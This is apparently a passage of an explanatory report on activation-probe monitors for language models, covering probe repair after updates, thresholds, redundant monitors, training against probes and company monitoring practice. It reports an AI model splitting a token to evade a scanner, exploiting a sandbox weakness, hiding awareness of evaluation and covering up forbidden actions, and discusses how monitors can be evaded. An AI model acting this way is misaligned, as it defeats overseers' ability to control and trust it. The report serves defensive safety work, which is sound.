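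Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70, which is a fairly lenient criterion, but typical results were much better. The personal-information probes had an AUROC of 0.855 before the update and lost 0.13 to 0.15 after it. Realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the improvement came from matching the two models.

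Shire and Kim's probes didn't lose their ability to rank examples after the updates, but realignment didn't reliably repair the threshold. Shire and Kim tried a ridge map, which can stretch and combine activations, and a Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect them after centring. They tested each map on three groups of nine updates, one of which consisted of their own fine-tuned models. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 updates with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map.

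One possible reason is a shortage of data. For a model with 4,096 activations, A has nearly 17 million entries, and Shire and Kim fitted it to about 1,000 prompts. A ridge penalty makes the fit possible by pulling the translated activations towards their average, which can change the spread of the scores and so the share above T. Whatever the reason, a developer who realigns a probe should set its threshold again afterwards.

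### Fitting a new probe or avoiding the old coordinates

A developer can also fit a new w to the updated model. For a monitor of user requests, the old labels still apply because whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model. The developer only needs to run the old training prompts through the new model and fit again. For a property of the model itself, such as deception, the old labels may no longer be right. The updated model may honestly answer a question that the old model answered deceptively, or it may believe something different, so the developer has to repeat at least part of the labelling.

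Bakker and Louizos propose a probe that depends less on one model's coordinates. They choose a few hundred reference texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. The angle between vectors u and v is

arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 angles, regardless of how many activations the model has, and the probe uses these angles as its inputs. After fine-tuning, anchored probes that combined several layers lost 3 to 4 points of AUROC on the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 8 to 10 for ordinary probes. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the anchored probes lost about 1 point or less, compared with 5 to 8 for ordinary probes.

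Such a probe can even transfer to a model from another company. On average it kept at least 85 per cent of the margin by which its AUROC exceeded chance (0.5), so an original AUROC of 0.90 would become at least 0.84. Detection at a fixed false-positive rate suffered more. In one safety test, AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.84, while detection at 10 per cent false positives fell from 82 to 61 per cent. Some transfers failed outright. A probe that predicted whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct had an AUROC of 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, although one trained on that model reached 0.79. Anchoring can reduce the need for repairs, but the operator still has to test the monitor on the new model.

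The repairs differ mainly in what they restore:

| Repair | What the developer needs | Ranking of harmful above harmless | False-positive rate at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Harmless prompts | Unchanged | Returns to target |
| Restandardise | The original balanced training prompts | Largely unchanged if only averages and spreads moved | Close to target, but up to 1.7 times as high |
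| Realign | The same prompts run through both models | Mostly restored | Often off target |
| Fit a new probe | Labels that are valid for the new model | Mostly restored | Needs a new threshold |

All of these checks and repairs assume that the developer can trust both the update and the reference prompts.

### An order of work for update day

The following procedure combines these results with plant practice. No published study has tested it as a whole.

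1. **Prepare before the update.** Keep the old model, the probe, its threshold and its training prompts. Collect several thousand recent harmless prompts, and have someone read the highest-scoring ones to make sure they are harmless. Keep a separate set of labelled harmful prompts of every important kind.

2. **List what has changed.** Include quantization, chat format and default system prompt as well as the weights. If the new model has a different number of activations, an ordinary probe can't run on it, and the developer has to fit a new one. If there are too many monitors to check in a day, start with those most likely to fail after this kind of update.

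3. **Count false alarms at the old threshold.** Run the harmless prompts through the new model in the format it will use in service. If 64 of 6,400 reached T before the update and 218 do so now, the rate has risen by a factor of 3.4. Count each language, length and type of conversation separately, since a rise in one group can cancel a fall in another.

4. **Re-set the threshold if the rate has moved.** Use half of the harmless prompts and keep the rest for the final test. If the monitor needs a guaranteed limit on false alarms, use the highest-scores method on the new model's scores.

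5. **Measure detection at the threshold now in force.** Do this for each kind of harmful prompt. With 200 prompts of one kind, a detection rate near 74 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a fall to 37 per cent would be unmistakable. Compare the result with the detection rate before the update, and use the AUROC only to help find the cause of a fall.

6. **Repair the probe if detection is too low.** Fit a new probe if the old labels are still valid, and otherwise try realignment. Then set the threshold again, because either repair changes the scores.

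7. **Repeat the acceptance test on prompts that played no part in the repair.** Apply the limits the monitor had to meet when it first went into service. If it fails them, keep the old model running until a repair passes.

8. **Label a sample of real traffic soon after release.** Stored prompts show how the new model changes the scores of old requests, but users may also send the new model different requests.

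## Deciding what a reading may trigger and what must back it up

An activation monitor can trigger a log entry, a review or a blocked answer. A mistaken log entry is almost harmless, but a mistaken block turns away a legitimate user. Industrial plants have a formal standard for deciding how much a single instrument may trigger.

### Control and protection in a plant

Suppose a controller uses a soft sensor's estimate to set the steam flow to a distillation column. If the estimate is wrong, the controller may add too much heat and raise the pressure, and something else then has to shut off the steam.

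IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, treats control and safety as separate jobs. The control system continuously adjusts the plant to keep it running well. The safety system acts only when a measurement passes a limit, and it then brings the plant to a safe state, for example by closing a valve.

If both systems relied on the same pressure gauge and it stuck at a normal reading, the controller could overheat the column while the safety system detected nothing. The standard therefore requires engineers to keep the safety system independent enough that faults in the control system can't compromise it. The two systems may share a device only if an analysis shows that the remaining risk is acceptable.

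Engineers retune controllers and update soft sensors often, sometimes daily, but they change safety functions less often and only after a formal review.

The standard rates a safety function by how often it fails when needed. One that fails in 1 per cent of emergencies reduces the risk by a factor of 100. Engineers who count the ordinary control system as a layer of protection may claim a factor of at most 10 for it, however reliable they believe it to be. By the same measure, an activation monitor that misses 10 per cent of attacks reduces the risk by a factor of 10, but only if real attacks resemble the test cases and someone stops every attack it flags.

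### Misses with a shared cause

An operator can add a second monitor and act if either raises an alarm. If each misses 10 per cent of attacks and their misses are independent, 1 per cent of attacks (0.1 × 0.1) will get past both.

Now suppose that 30 per cent of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a language missing from the training data. These shared misses make up 3 per cent of all attacks. Each monitor misses another 7 per cent from independent causes, and these misses coincide in about 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5 per cent of attacks. Together the monitors miss about 3.5 per cent, so the pair reduces the risk by a factor of 29 instead of 100.

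The table compares several rules on the assumption that a shared cause affects every monitor at once and that each monitor has an independent false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks missed, independent | Attacks missed, 30% shared | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1% | 3.5% | 2% |
| Both of two | 19% | 16.5% | 0.01% |
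| Any of three | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 4.4% | 0.03% |

When some misses have shared causes, adding a third monitor to the "either" rule lowers the miss rate only from 3.5 to 3.0 per cent, because similar monitors all miss the same 3 per cent. Halving that shared part would help more, lowering the miss rate for two monitors to about 2.2 per cent. Plants often use two-out-of-three voting for shutdowns because it keeps false alarms rare without giving up much detection.

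A developer can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same attacks and counting how many get past both. In 100 attacks, the expected count is 1 if the misses are independent and 3 or 4 if 30 per cent are shared. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the developer needs several hundred attacks to tell the two cases apart.

### How different two monitors can be

Two probes on one model receive the same activations, so if those activations are identical for a toxicologist and a poisoner, both probes fail to tell them apart. The probes usually learn from the same labels, so they may also learn the same labeling mistakes, and a model update can shift both scores at once. Training the probes on different layers or examples removes some fitting errors, but it can't remove these shared causes of error. Johnston and colleagues' anomaly detectors, which used activations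 in several ways, still mostly failed on the same datasets.

A text classifier with its own weights shares fewer causes of error with a probe. For example, an update to the monitored model doesn't change the classifier's scores. *Activation Monitoring* found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, which supports combining them. So does the Gemini cascade, which beat its language model alone. But both monitors depend on the same words. When Kramár and colleagues tested attacks disguised as stories, their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both missed far more of them than of plain attacks. An attacker who knows about both monitors can also look for prompts that defeat both, so errors that are uncorrelated on ordinary test cases may become correlated under attack.

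Anthropic uses a text check that needs less compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each of its own conversations. After a response, the software appends a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. The check adds little compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

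At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how many harmful conversations both missed. More tellingly, self-assessment has since June uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found, so the methods don't all miss the same cases.

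Self-assessment is better suited to detecting misuse by users than deception by the model, because a model that is deceiving its user has the same reason to deceive its assessor. It can also miss misuse, since a jailbreak that gets the model to help may also lead it to rate the request as harmless.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders turn activations into sentences. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation vector. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the vector from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together, rewarding them when the reconstruction came close to the original.

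Such a tool needs no labels for the target property, so its descriptions can mention things nobody was looking for, which a second probe can't do. A deception probe, for example, gives one number for something its developer thought of in advance. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Automated investigators that had the tool also did better than the baselines on a test of working out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

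The descriptions can still be wrong. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward a description for being true or even readable, so a false phrase isn't penalized if the reconstructor ignores it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt and observing whether the behaviour changed. The tool also reads the same activations as the probe, so it can't reveal a user's intent if those activations don't contain it. Its output is best used as a lead for an investigator, who then looks for evidence elsewhere.

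### Sensors that an attacker controls

Redundancy arithmetic deals with accidental faults. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014), in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks*, asked how many sensors an attacker can take over before an engineer can no longer recover a plant's state. They considered a linear system, like the column with two fading disturbances, and let the attacker replace the readings of up to s sensors with any values. The engineer knows s but not which sensors the attacker controls.

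The engineer can recover the state, whatever the attacker does, exactly when the system remains observable after the removal of *any* 2s sensors.

The number is 2s because the attacker can make two different states look alike. Suppose states x and x′ give identical readings on all but 2s sensors. If the true state is x, the attacker makes half of those 2s sensors show what they would show under x′. If the true state is x′, the attacker makes the other half show what they would show under x. The engineer receives the same readings in both cases. If no such pair of states exists, only one state fits the readings with at most s corrupted sensors.

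Take the column with A = diag(0.9, 0.5) and three sensors, one of which the attacker may control:

| Sensor | What it measures | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0 |

Either there is no disturbance and sensor 2 is corrupted, or x₂ started at 1 and sensor 3 is corrupted. The engineer can tell that a sensor is corrupted but not which one. Removing sensors 2 and 3 leaves only sensor 1, which never responds to x₂, so the system fails the test for s = 1. If all three sensors measured x₁ + x₂, any one of them could recover both disturbances, and the engineer could identify the corrupted sensor because the other two would agree.

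Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for language models. Nobody has equations like A and C for harmful intent. The theorem also assumes that uncorrupted sensors are accurate, but probes make mistakes even without an attacker. Most importantly, it assumes that an attacker can corrupt at most s sensors. An attacker's prompt changes the model's activations, which are the input to every probe, even though the software still records them correctly. Ten probes may then count as one sensor, in which case a majority vote among them wouldn't help.

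The argument about two indistinguishable cases still applies loosely. When a probe and a text classifier disagree, the operator knows that one of them is wrong but not which. To find out, the operator needs a third source that the same prompt is unlikely to have distorted, such as a record of what an agent did to the files on a server.

### When a reading drives control

Once a controller acts on a soft sensor's estimate, the plant stops behaving as it did when engineers collected the data.

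Suppose operators used to raise the reflux whenever purity was falling. In the old records, high reflux goes with low purity, although more reflux makes the product purer. A formula fitted to those records could give reflux a negative weight. The formula may predict well as long as people run the column the old way. But if a controller uses it, a low estimate makes the controller raise the reflux, which lowers the estimate further, so the controller raises the reflux again.

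Even a sound soft sensor becomes harder to check once a controller acts on its estimates. If the controller holds the estimate at exactly 99 per cent, any remaining variation in the assays comes from errors in the soft sensor or the laboratory. The correlation between estimates and assays then disappears, even though the soft sensor is no worse. Engineers can still test the sensor by deliberately moving the target slightly and checking whether the assays change with it.

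A monitor that blocks answers changes its traffic in a similar way. Attackers notice which prompts fail and rewrite them, so the monitor misses a growing share of the attacks.

### Training against a probe

The feedback is strongest when developers use a probe's score to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with a probe as the only signal for safer behaviour. The tests covered harmfulness in two models that don't refuse requests (Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed) and honesty in Qwen3-14B.

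At each step the model wrote answers, and the probe gave every token a score z, with positive scores for harmful or dishonest text. With one probe, the loss for a token was

max(0, 1 + z)

which is zero once the score is −1 or lower. A second term kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

For a linear probe, z = w·h + b, so the quickest way to reduce the loss is to move the activations h directly against w. This can be done without changing the model's answer, and roughly that happened when the researchers kept the probe frozen. The loss fell to zero as the activations moved across the probe's boundary, but the model kept complying, and harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 for how much an answer helps with a harmful request.

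They then updated the probe after each step by running the original labelled examples (750 harmful and 750 harmless answers for the harmfulness probes) through the current model and training the probe a little further. This made harmful answers much less common. On the MASK benchmark, Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several linear probes combined, with no loss of general ability.

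The researchers finally fitted new linear probes from scratch to the trained models. The table gives AUROCs at the best layer.

| Model and property | Before training | After training against one linear probe | After training against 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

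So both properties remained about as easy to detect as before. This is evidence against a blanket ban on training with interpretability tools, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called "the most forbidden technique" because models may learn to evade the tools. But the new probes were tested on held-out examples of the same kind as their training data. Their AUROC on prepared lies doesn't establish that they would catch the lies the trained model still tells, and it doesn't measure how well the old threshold works.

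The models also didn't always become safer in the way a developer would want, since they explicitly refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests. Asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other answers, especially from Mistral, were garbled. The honesty training didn't have this side effect. The researchers call the results a proof of concept because they tested the models with standard attacks rather than ones designed to defeat this training.

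Plant practice suggests that developers who use a probe to steer training should not use the same probe to certify the result. A separate probe gives some protection, but if its weights are similar to the first probe's, training will shift its scores too. It is safer to fit the monitoring probe after training, with labels that were not used in training, and to back it up with behavioural tests.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

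Neither company relies on activation probes alone. In October, OpenAI described them as only the bottom layer of its internal monitoring. The company tests the whole system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and runs red-team exercises, in which testers try to defeat the monitoring. It also describes the risk of teaching agents to hide their behaviour as a separate problem.

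A monitor needs to consider more than one action at a time, because each step can look acceptable by itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for days. A scanner blocked one of the model's actions after detecting an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them again when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token.

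OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the session as a whole. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. There were few replays, and the model didn't always repeat what it had done the first time.

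The pause works because it is easy to undo. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and then tuned it to interrupt less often. If the monitor had been able to delete the model's work, its false alarms would have done far more harm.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists monitoring alongside alignment training, sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach, and safeguards that block requests. Of these, a sandbox is closest to a plant's safety system, because it can limit damage without estimating what the model intends. But a sandbox can also fail, and the long-running model once spent an hour finding a weakness in its own so it could post results on a public website.

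At Anthropic, Lindsey considers tools that inspect activations increasingly urgent, but the team does not yet find them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The tools serve as an additional check that may catch what reading the text misses. The team also uses interpretability after the fact, to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up a forbidden action. Unlike a monitor that must respond within a second, an investigator has time to look for other evidence.

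### Which actions need which evidence

How sure an operator must be depends on the cost of acting wrongly. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, C the cost of acting on a false alarm, and B the harm that acting on a true one prevents. Acting is worthwhile when pB is larger than (1 − p)C, which gives

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose B is 20 in every case, and the harm from acting needlessly is 0.1 for a second check, 5 for a block and 20 for suspending someone's account. The operator should then escalate to a second check when p is above 0.5 per cent, block when it is above 20 per cent and suspend the account when it is above 50 per cent.

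Take the monitor that raised 70 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones in a million conversations. Only 6.5 per cent of its alarms are true, which is enough to escalate but not to block. A text classifier then checks every alarm. It flags 80 per cent of harmful conversations, so it confirms 56 of the true alarms. How many false alarms it also confirms depends on whether the two monitors make the same mistakes:

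| False alarms that the classifier also flags | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share that are true | Action justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, its rate on ordinary traffic | 56 | 20 | 74% | Suspend |
| 30%, because both react to the same topics | 56 | 300 | 16% | Escalate |

Both rows use the same classifier. An operator who measured its false-positive rate only on ordinary traffic would expect the result in the first row but might suspend 300 innocent users. The relevant rate is the classifier's false-positive rate on the probe's false alarms, which reviewers can measure by labelling a sample of them.

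Plant practice and the results above suggest the following minimum evidence for each action. These pairings are inferences, not an established standard.

| Action | If the alarm is false | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log the exchange | Storage and some loss of privacy | A probe score |
| Escalate to another monitor | A little computation | A probe with a known false-positive rate at its threshold |
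| Pause an agent and ask the user | A delay | A probe or text monitor that has considered the whole session |
| Block an answer | A legitimate user gets no help | A probe and a text classifier, with error rates measured together on current traffic |
| Suspend an account or withdraw a model | Lasting harm to a user, or a costly interruption | A person's review of evidence that doesn't come from the activations |

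Some harm would happen before a review could prevent it. If an agent is about to delete a database, the operator can hold that one action while a stronger monitor checks it. This delays the action briefly, and the operator can still allow or block it. When an answer appears word by word, the software can also pause the output as soon as the probe flags it and resume if the second check finds nothing.

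Operators also act on the absence of an alarm, often without noticing. If a team lets an agent work outside its sandbox because the monitor has raised no alarm, the team is relying on the monitor's miss rate being low. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure that rate on open-ended real traffic, even though its latest monitor had performed perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code. A low score from such a monitor can justify skipping an expensive second check on one conversation, but not removing the sandbox.
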